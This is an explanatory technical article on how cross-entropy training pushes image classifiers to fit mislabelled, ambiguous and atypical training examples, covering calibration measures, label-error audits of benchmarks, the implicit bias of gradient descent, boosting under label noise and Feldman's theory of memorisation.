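# Forcing confident classification of outlier training examples, and what it does to calibration

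## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of outlier

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on pictures that people have labeled with their classes. In almost any large collection, some labels are wrong or doubtful, but the usual training procedure still pushes the classifier to give nearly all its probability to the labeled class of every example.

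If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat "dog", training pushes the classifier to output "dog" for it with a probability close to 100%, even though thousands of correctly labelled cats in the same training set point to "cat". A large enough network can do this by memorising the example, which means that it predicts the recorded label only because that example was in the training set. Researchers disagree about how this affects the network's probabilities on new pictures. Many networks trained this way give probabilities higher than their accuracy supports. But in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) corrupted each label in a training set with a 30% chance and got probabilities that were too low for the network's accuracy, after stopping training before the network had fitted all the labels.

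### From logits to confidence

A neural-network classifier first computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z_k is the logit of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the mislabelled photograph gets logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier predicts "cat", the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.936.

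The training target is a hard label, which puts probability 1 on "dog" and 0 on the rest. (A soft label would spread the probability over several classes.) Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded label. The loss for this photograph is 3.07. It would have been 0.07 if the annotator had written "cat", so this photograph adds about as much to the total loss as 46 correctly labelled ones like it.

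The margin of an example is the logit of its recorded label minus the highest other logit, which here is 1 − 4 = −3. A negative margin means the prediction contradicts the label. To give "dog" a probability of 99% while the other two logits stay the same, the network has to raise the dog logit from 1 to about 8.6. A network interpolates when it predicts every training label, including the wrong ones, and so has zero training error.

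### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Formally, P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and a calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. For example, if half the pictures are of cats and half are of dogs, a program that answers "cat" with 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated.

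With a finite test set, we have to group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by each group's share of the predictions. Here are ten invented predictions in three groups.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
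|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 (wrong), 0.96, 0.95 (wrong) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.185 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.72, 0.70 (wrong), 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.295. The classifier is overconfident in the top group and underconfident in the bottom one. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the two gaps do not cancel, and the total does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Over all ten predictions, average confidence is 0.795 and accuracy is 0.70, a difference of only 0.095.

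Ten predictions are far too few for a real measurement. Even with thousands, the estimate depends on how they are grouped, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that estimators of ECE can be strongly biased. They used 100 groups of equal size where other researchers use 15, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

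The most common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. The temperature is fitted on held-out data. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted classes stay the same. Because every input gets the same temperature, the method cannot correct errors that differ between kinds of input.

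### Four kinds of outlier

An outlier here is a training example that does not fit the pattern learned from the other examples. The cat recorded as "dog" is a mislabelled outlier, and the right output for it is its true class, "cat". Real cases can be much harder to spot. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The snake is a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert, and the team confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

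An ambiguous example has more than one plausible label. The picture may be poor, like a blurred animal at dusk that could be a cat or a fox, and the classifier should then spread its probability over the plausible classes in proportion to how likely each is. Or the picture may contain several things at once. One ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, all of them ImageNet classes. Volkov and colleagues point out that in such cases the search query that retrieved the picture typically determines the recorded label. Spreading the probability is also the best a softmax classifier can do here, but it is a compromise because all the labels are true at once and the probabilities must still add up to one.

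Suppose a training set of cats, dogs and foxes includes a photograph of a teapot, labelled "dog" because the form required an answer. This example is unclassifiable because none of the available classes applies, so the right output is no class. Softmax cannot produce that output, since even an equal split over the three classes means that the photograph shows one of them but it is unknown which. Some training methods therefore add abstention, an option to give no class, with a penalty set by the loss.

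The remaining kind of outlier is an atypical example, meaning an input unlike most of the training data, with a correct label. For example, a training set might contain one hairless cat, labelled "cat", among thousands of furred ones. The classifier should output the recorded class, with confidence limited by how little evidence there is. One hairless cat is some evidence that the next one is a cat, but hardly enough to justify 99% confidence.

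The boundaries between these four kinds are not sharp. A herpetologist would call the snake mislabelled, while most other people would find it ambiguous. Automatic methods have trouble telling the kinds apart because the model can give the recorded label a low probability in all four. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used such disagreement between model and label to flag suspect labels, then asked people to check them. On average, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. One false alarm was an unusual picture correctly labelled "airplane", which showed a runway from inside a cockpit.

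Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, show the same confusion of rare examples with mislabeled ones in a toy problem. One class holds 90% of the points and the other 10%, and each contains five wrong labels. A detector based on uncalibrated confidence gave its lowest trust scores to points in the small class.

Using many models instead of one only partly helps to separate mislabelled examples from hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026, Meta) examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a settled human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object for which no model predicted a class that was present. An example that every model misclassifies is therefore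 more likely to be mislabelled than hard, but deleting all such examples would also remove some correctly labelled ones.

### How common wrong labels are

Northcutt and colleagues checked ten widely used test sets for label errors. They flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predicted probabilities on examples outside its training data, then showed the flagged examples (or a sample of them, for the two largest sets) to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

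| Test set | Contents | Labels in error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
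| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

These are lower bounds, since the workers never saw the unflagged examples. The 2,916 errors in ImageNet also give a rough idea of the mix of error types. A majority of workers preferred the model's suggested label in 1,428 cases, saw both classes in 597, and saw neither in 293. They reached no majority in the other 598. An answer of "neither" doesn't reliably mean that a picture is unclassifiable, because workers were shown only two labels and the right one may have been among the other 998.

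Experts then reviewed ImageNet pictures that the models had not flagged and found problems in 16% of those too, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole validation set to nearly 20%. Volkov and colleagues later had trained annotators review all 50,000 validation images again. By their count, about 12% of the labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% contain nothing from any ImageNet class.

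Much of the gap between 20% and 12% comes from how errors were counted. The experts counted a picture as an error if it also showed a second class, whereas the newer audit accepts the recorded label if it matches any object present. Removing the multi-class pictures from the experts' figures leaves roughly 9%. Some disagreement remains under any rule, however. Guo compared the new annotations with an older relabelling from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. The error rate under the older relabelling is 15.7%.

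All these figures describe test labels, but a network has to fit the training labels, about which much less is known. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of earlier audits, reports a cross-validation in which models predicted only examples held out from their own training. Their predictions matched about 90% of ImageNet's training labels, and the other 10% includes both wrong labels and the models' own mistakes. The review also mentions groups of duplicate photographs in which every copy has a different label, so no single prediction can match them all. Labels are often worse outside well-kept benchmarks. Chibane and colleagues used 19 text and table datasets labelled by hand-written rules, and between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong.

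However, a wrong label need not be an outlier. If annotators keep making the same mistake, it becomes part of the pattern, and a network can learn it without memorising anything. Northcutt and colleagues saw signs of this when they ranked 34 ImageNet models on only the mislabelled test images. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. These images were not in the training set, so NASNet must have learned patterns in the errors. Forced memorisation concerns errors that follow no such pattern.

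### Where the worry about overconfidence began

In 2005 researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on tasks with two classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) changed the general view. It compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, against LeNet's 0.049. Most of the networks tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 0.013.

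Guo and colleagues linked miscalibration to three trends: larger networks, batch normalisation (a rescaling of signals inside the network that speeds up training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have proved that these caused it. Once a network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by raising its confidence in them. Late in the ResNet's training, cross-entropy on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved. This explanation is not specific to outliers, because Guo and colleagues varied the networks but not the labels, and it would also apply to a clean training set.

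Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models and found that several recent families, including the Vision Transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, though, the larger models had somewhat higher calibration error. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling stayed near 0.018 as the data grew roughly 300-fold.

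Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some newer models are underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, had an ECE of 0.094 because it was underconfident, and temperature scaling cut this to 0.016. EVA and BEiT, two other recent models, were also underconfident. All three differ from older networks in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the comparison doesn't show which of these lowered their confidence. The calibration ranking also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

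Wrong test labels also distort calibration measurements. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always predicts the true class at 99% scores 88% accuracy and looks overconfident by 11 points. But wrong labels can hardly explain ConvNeXt's underconfidence. When Volkov and colleagues rescored supervised models with corrected labels, accuracy rose by between 0.05 and 1.2 points, and a similar gain would make ConvNeXt slightly more underconfident than it already appears.

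## How the loss pushes every training example towards certainty

A network learns by gradient descent, which changes its weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits measures how much the loss changes when each logit changes slightly, and it shows how these steps affect a mislabelled example.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

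Let y be the recorded label of an example. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of cross-entropy gives

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Now differentiate with respect to the logit of class k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the recorded label and 0 otherwise. The second term contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k,

where the target t_k is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. In words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Gradient descent moves against it, so it pushes the recorded label's logit up in proportion to the probability that label still lacks. It pushes each other logit down in proportion to the probability that class has.

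The photograph of a cat with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has these gradients under the wrong label and under the right one:

| Class | Probability | Gradient if the label is "dog" | Gradient if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.936 | +0.936 | −0.064 |
| dog | 0.047 | −0.953 | +0.047 |
| fox | 0.017 | +0.017 | +0.017 |

The wrong label produces a gradient on its logit about 15 times as large as the right label would produce on its own. The gradient depends only on the prediction and the recorded label, so it is the same whether the label is a typing error, a guess about a blurred picture or a correct label for a very unusual cat.

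*Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (Martinez and Stiefelhagen, 2018) describes the same fact by differentiating the loss with respect to the logarithm of the recorded label's probability, which gives −1 for every example, however implausible its label. The two results agree because the derivative of that logarithm with respect to the label's logit is 1 − p_y. The paper proposes a loss that damps the gradient when the recorded label has a very low probability.

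### One outlier against 55 fitted examples

With two classes, the recorded label has probability 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin, and the loss is log(1 + e^−m). The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is one minus that probability.

| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
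| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.982 for an outlier at a margin of −4 and 0.018 for a fitted example at +4, so the outlier's gradient is about 55 times as large. For the model to assign 99% probability to the outlier's recorded label, the margin has to rise by about 8.6, from −4 to 4.6.

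Whether the network becomes certain of an example's label depends on the other examples, because all of them share the network's weights. Suppose the training set contains a cat mislabelled "dog" and 55 correctly labelled cats so similar to it that the network gives all 56 the same logits. Any step towards "dog" for the outlier also moves the other 55 towards "dog", and their loss pushes the network back towards "cat". These pushes balance when the network gives "cat" a probability of 55/56, or 98.2%, which is a margin of about 4 for the correctly labelled cats and −4 for the outlier. The network stays there unless it learns to use some detail of the outlier, such as an odd background, to raise that one margin without lowering the others.

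### Why the push never ends

The loss keeps pushing up the probability of an example's label even after the network has fitted the example. The push would be zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax gives only at an infinite margin. But the push weakens as the margin grows. At a large margin m, it is close to e^−m, so the margin grows like the logarithm of training time. Going from 99% to 99.9% on one example therefore takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 99% did.

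The network can also lower its loss without changing any prediction by scaling up all its logits, which has the same effect as a temperature below 1. Doubling the cat photograph's logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.936 to 0.997. The loss falls from 0.07 to 0.003 if the label is "cat", but rises from 3.07 to 6.00 if the label is "dog". An outlier that the network has not fitted therefore adds more to the loss when the logits are larger. Once the network has fitted every label, larger logits lower the loss on the whole training set.

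In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), Wei, Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average size of its logits kept growing during training. The logits also grew on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The network classified one such photograph with a reported confidence of 1.0. In response, they fixed the size of the logits during training, a method called logit normalisation.

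In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where this growth leads in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the input features. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights, w\*, classifies every training example correctly. At any finite weights, each example's contribution to the gradient descent step has a positive component along w\*, so the contributions cannot cancel and the gradient cannot be zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen here only if the weights grow without limit.

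They also found the rate and the direction. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is fixed and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The vector ŵ gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ only in proportion to 1/log t for almost all data sets. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, describes it, late training increases the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

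Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and ŵ is a combination of the examples closest to the boundary. A memorised outlier is likely to be among them because it sits among examples of another class. It can then help determine the classifier's final direction, even in a training set of many thousands of examples.

The theory is less complete for networks. Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to cross-entropy with several classes, and to networks in which training changes only one layer, under further conditions. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, covered linear networks of any depth. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, credits Lyu and Li (2020) with an extension to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed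 power. The direction in which the weights grow also depends on the training method. For instance, the optimiser Adam ended in a different direction in a small test by Soudry and colleagues. Unlimited growth requires fewer conditions, because a loss with no minimum at finite weights can approach zero only if the weights keep growing. Weight decay gives the total loss a minimum at finite weights, which fits the link Guo and colleagues saw between weaker weight decay and miscalibration.

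Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, for far longer than usual:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Size of last layer's weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
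| 2000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

On validation examples, which the network does not train on, the error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss more than doubled. Larger weights make the network more confident in its mistakes as well as in its correct answers, and in the linear theory the loss on the mistakes grows like log t. If nearly all of the final validation loss comes from the 8.9% of predictions that are wrong, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the recorded label.

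Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advise developers to watch the validation error instead. This is reasonable advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the rising loss is a real deterioration for anyone who needs the probabilities. The experiment added no label noise, so, like the results of Guo and colleagues, it does not show that outliers cause the loss to rise.

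### Doesn't cross-entropy reward true probabilities?

A well-known objection is that training with cross-entropy should produce calibrated classifiers, not the overconfident ones that Guo and colleagues found. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by giving each label its true probability.

The objection is correct when the same input has many labels. Suppose ten annotators label one blurred photograph, nine as "cat" and one as "dog". If the network gives "cat" a probability p, its average loss is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), and the average gradient for the cat logit is p − 0.9. The gradient is zero at p = 0.9, where the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.325. At p = 0.99 the average loss would be 0.470, so the loss penalises overconfidence here.

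Now suppose the training set contains the photograph only once, with the tenth annotator's label, "dog". The loss is then −log(1 − p), which keeps falling as the probability of "dog" approaches 100%. The training set contains no record that nine out of ten people would have written "cat". If the network can separate this photograph from the others, the loss is lowest when it assigns "dog" a probability close to 100%.

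Most training sets lie between these cases, with many similar pictures and one label for each. Suppose nine of ten similar photographs are labelled "cat" and one is labelled "dog". A model that cannot tell them apart does best by giving "cat" 90% on all ten, with an average loss of 0.325. A model that can distinguish the photograph labelled "dog" can give it nearly 100% "dog" and the other nine nearly 100% "cat", which brings the average loss close to zero. Memorising the outlier therefore also raises confidence on the nine ordinary examples, because the conflicting label no longer limits it to 90%.

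The theorem about proper scoring rules concerns the expected loss over all the labels an input might get, while training minimises the loss over the labels it did get. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best score under cross-entropy for two classes as log(η / (1 − η)), where η is the true probability of the first class. This score is 2.2 when η is 90%, 4.6 when it is 99%, and infinite when it is 100%. A single label makes the observed frequency 0% or 100%, so for a model that treats each example separately, the score that minimises the training loss is infinite even when the true probability is 90%.

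Hu and colleagues prefer the square loss, for which the best score is 2η − 1. This always lies between −1 and 1, so the score is no longer pushed to grow without limit. But if the model can isolate an example with a single label, the best score for that example is still 1 or −1, meaning full certainty. Their proof that the square loss recovers true probabilities applies to very wide networks under assumptions about the data and the training, including a penalty on the weights when labels are random.

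Cross-entropy forces a network into certainty about an outlier only when that input has a single label and the network has enough capacity to isolate it. The duplicate ImageNet photographs with conflicting labels are a rare exception to the single-label condition.

Even a network that has learned the labelling frequencies perfectly can be underconfident. The 90% is the probability that an annotator writes "cat", which may differ from the probability that the animal is a cat. If the photograph is clear and the tenth annotator pressed the wrong key, the probability that the animal is a cat is close to 100%.

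### The same problem in boosting

Researchers ran into a version of this problem in the 1990s with boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, often decision trees, into one weighted vote. The best-known algorithm, AdaBoost, adds one classifier at a time and gives more weight to examples the last one got wrong. In effect it minimises the exponential loss e^−m, where m is the score for the recorded label, positive if the vote matches that label and negative if it doesn't. An example's weight is proportional to e^−m, so an outlier at −4 weighs about 3,000 times as much as a fitted example at +4, compared with 55 times under cross-entropy.

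LogitBoost, a later variant of AdaBoost, uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. This is cross-entropy for two classes. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that a mislabelled example with a large negative margin has a loss of e^−m under AdaBoost but only about −m under LogitBoost. At a margin of −10, the loss is about 22,000 under AdaBoost and about 10 under LogitBoost.

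Dietterich (1999) tested AdaBoost on 33 data sets in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. Without added noise, it was significantly better than a single tree on 17 of them and never significantly worse. He then replaced 5% to 20% of the labels in nine of the data sets with random wrong ones. He compared AdaBoost with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees an equal vote.

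| Wrong labels added | AdaBoost against a single tree (wins–losses–ties) | AdaBoost against bagging (wins–losses–ties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 |

AdaBoost had already lost its advantage when 5% of the labels were wrong. Dietterich suspected that it was putting too much weight on the wrong labels, and he checked this on one data set in which 560 of the 2,800 examples had corrupted labels. Those 560 examples soon carried half of the total weight, so they weighed on average four times as much as the clean ones. The individual trees came close to random guessing. Bagging may have coped better because each resample leaves out 36.8% of the examples on average, so many trees never see a given wrong label, but Dietterich did not test this explanation.

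Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that switching to a gentler convex loss is not enough. Their proof covers boosters that minimise any convex loss meeting mild conditions, including the logistic loss. For every such loss and every rate of random label flips below 50%, they constructed a data set that the booster learns perfectly without noise but gets half wrong with it. Neither stopping early nor setting a fixed limit on the total size of the voting weights prevents the failure.

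The construction needs only four examples, all of class +1, with two features each. One lies at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. The booster gives each feature a weight and predicts the sign of the weighted sum, so the first feature alone is enough to classify all four correctly.

With the logistic loss, γ = 0.03 and a 10% chance that a label flips, the booster would ideally give +1 a probability of 90% everywhere, which requires a score of 2.2. With the first feature alone, the three small examples reach that score only if its weight is 73. But then (1, 0) also has a score of 73, and every flipped copy of it has a loss of 73. The loss is instead lowest when the two features have weights of about 2.6 and 6.1. These weights give the two examples at (0.03, −0.03) a score of about −0.1, which misclassifies them.

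Long and Servedio also ran a larger simulation with 4,000 examples, 21 features and 10% label noise. Before the noise was added, a majority vote over the features would have classified every example correctly. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss rises only linearly for wrong predictions. The softer losses helped only a little. The theorem also became an argument for non-convex losses, which *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) takes up.

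Later work disputes that the convex loss causes the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace it to the linear model. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) makes the same case with a booster that also minimises a convex loss. This booster can fail badly on Long and Servedio's data when it learns a linear model, but with several other types of model it learns the best possible predictor at any noise level. Long and Servedio had already pointed out that a model free to choose any score could give every error the same small loss by keeping its confidence equally low.

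In the four-example problem, such a model would give the more common label 90% at every point, because the noise puts both labels on each point in a ratio of nine to one. Extra capacity helps there because the labels repeat, but when each training picture has only one label, it lets a network fit each wrong label separately.

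## Why networks memorise outliers

A network can lower its cross-entropy by memorising an outlier, but that doesn't explain why networks that do so are also among the most accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that when data contain many rare cases, a learner has to memorise some useless labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. For such data, this contradicts the classical view that fitting wrong labels reduces accuracy on new inputs, and that developers should therefore limit a model's capacity until it stops fitting them.

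### The memorisation score

Feldman defines the memorisation score of a training example i, with input x_i and recorded label y_i, as

mem(i) = P(predict y_i for x_i | trained with i) − P(predict y_i for x_i | trained without i).

These are probabilities because training is partly random. For instance, each run starts from different random weights. Suppose we train 100 networks on a set of animal photographs that includes a given example, and 100 more on the same set without it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

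| Example | Predict recorded label, trained with it | Predict recorded label, trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat labelled "cat" | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Ordinary cat labelled "dog" | 95% | 1% | 0.94 |
| Hairless cat labelled "cat" | 97% | 20% | 0.77 |

The network can learn how to label the ordinary cat from the other cats, so including it in the training set changes almost nothing. The network predicts "dog" for the mislabelled cat only if that example is in the training set, so its score is high. The hairless cat also has a high score, although its label is correct. A low score can also mean that the network never fitted the example. If a small network predicts "dog" for the mislabelled cat in 3% of runs with the example and 1% without it, the score is the difference, only 0.02.

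The average score over the training set is almost exactly the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

The class "bird" contains many species, photographed in many poses and settings. A few of these groups of images are common, but many are rare. Feldman models each class as a mixture of such groups and calls the data long-tailed when the rare groups together make up a large share of it. Many groups will then appear only once in the training set.

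If a group has a true frequency of about 1/n, memorising the label of its only training example can correct the predictions for about 1/n of new inputs. If the group is far rarer, memorising that label gains almost nothing. Both cases look the same in the training data, which contains one example of the group either way.

In one of Feldman's illustrations, the training set has 1,000 examples and two classes. Half of all inputs come from 500 uncommon groups, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 very rare groups, each with a frequency of one in a million. A coin flip decides each group's label, so knowing one group's label doesn't help predict another's. A given uncommon group appears exactly once in the training set with probability 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999, or 0.368.

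| | Uncommon groups | Very rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups seen exactly once | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new inputs from these groups | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| Error avoided by memorising their labels instead of guessing | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

A learner that memorises every label has an error of about 34%, all of it on groups it has never seen. If it guesses on the groups it has seen only once, the error rises to about 43%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 184 uncommon groups. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore the other 500 examples and increase its error by just 0.025 percentage points, but a learner that sees only the training set has to memorise all 684 to get the benefit.

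Feldman's theorem puts a price on each label left unfitted. The learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples it gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. This ratio is the expected frequency of a group that has turned up exactly once. In the example above it is about 0.27/n, since 184 of the 684 once-seen groups have a frequency of 1/n and the rest hardly count.

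Feldman also calculated the error added by not fitting such examples under a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and each one left unfitted adds at least 0.47/n to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

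The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner cannot work out a rare group's label from the other groups. If a network can recognise a hairless cat by its face, it has no need to memorise the label.
- Groups with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial part of the data. Feldman proved that if such groups are missing, the cost of ignoring once-seen examples is negligible, however many there are.
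- Fitting one example changes the predictions for the rest of its group. Feldman proved this for certain linear classifiers with many input features, provided the groups are different enough from each other. For deep networks he argues only that it is likely.
- All members of a group share one true label, so the basic model leaves out ambiguous examples.

The argument extends to wrong labels as long as the recorded label is still the most probable one. Suppose 20% of the labels are replaced with labels drawn at random from ten classes. Some draws hit the right class, so a recorded label is correct with a probability of 82%, and each of the other nine classes has a probability of 2%. Feldman's theorem multiplies the extra error from not fitting an example by the gap between these two probabilities, here 0.8. Memorising every once-seen label therefore still reduces expected error, although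 18% of the labels are wrong.

Feldman's argument supports memorising a wrong label on a hairless cat, because the training set contains no better evidence of what the label should be. For an ordinary cat labelled "dog", thousands of other cats show the correct label, and Feldman points out that memorising such an error is unnecessary and can be harmful.

### Experiments on images and text

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real data. Computing the score directly requires retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of runs for a set of 50,000 examples. They instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. Each CIFAR-100 example was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and absent from that of about 1,200. Comparing these two groups for each example gives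 estimates of all the scores from the same set of networks, although the estimates apply to networks trained on 70% of the data, not all of it.

High memorisation scores were common. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples scored above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet's scored 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang found that the images with scores near 1 were a mix of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled examples. Removing that 32% from ImageNet's training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6.

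The theory also predicts that a memorised example will help with a few similar test pictures and hardly affect the rest. To check this, Feldman and Zhang estimated how much each training example raised accuracy on each test picture. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs from the same class in which a training example with a memorisation score of at least 0.25 raised accuracy on a test picture by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involve 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training example. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary much less.

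Removing the training examples in these pairs from CIFAR-100, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of this benefit comes from how the data was collected, because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

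A more serious limit is that Feldman and Zhang removed correctly and incorrectly labelled examples together. Their results show that the memorised examples are valuable as a group, but not that memorising the wrong labels among them helps. Removing a picture also deprives the network of whatever else it might have learned from it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memorising the label.

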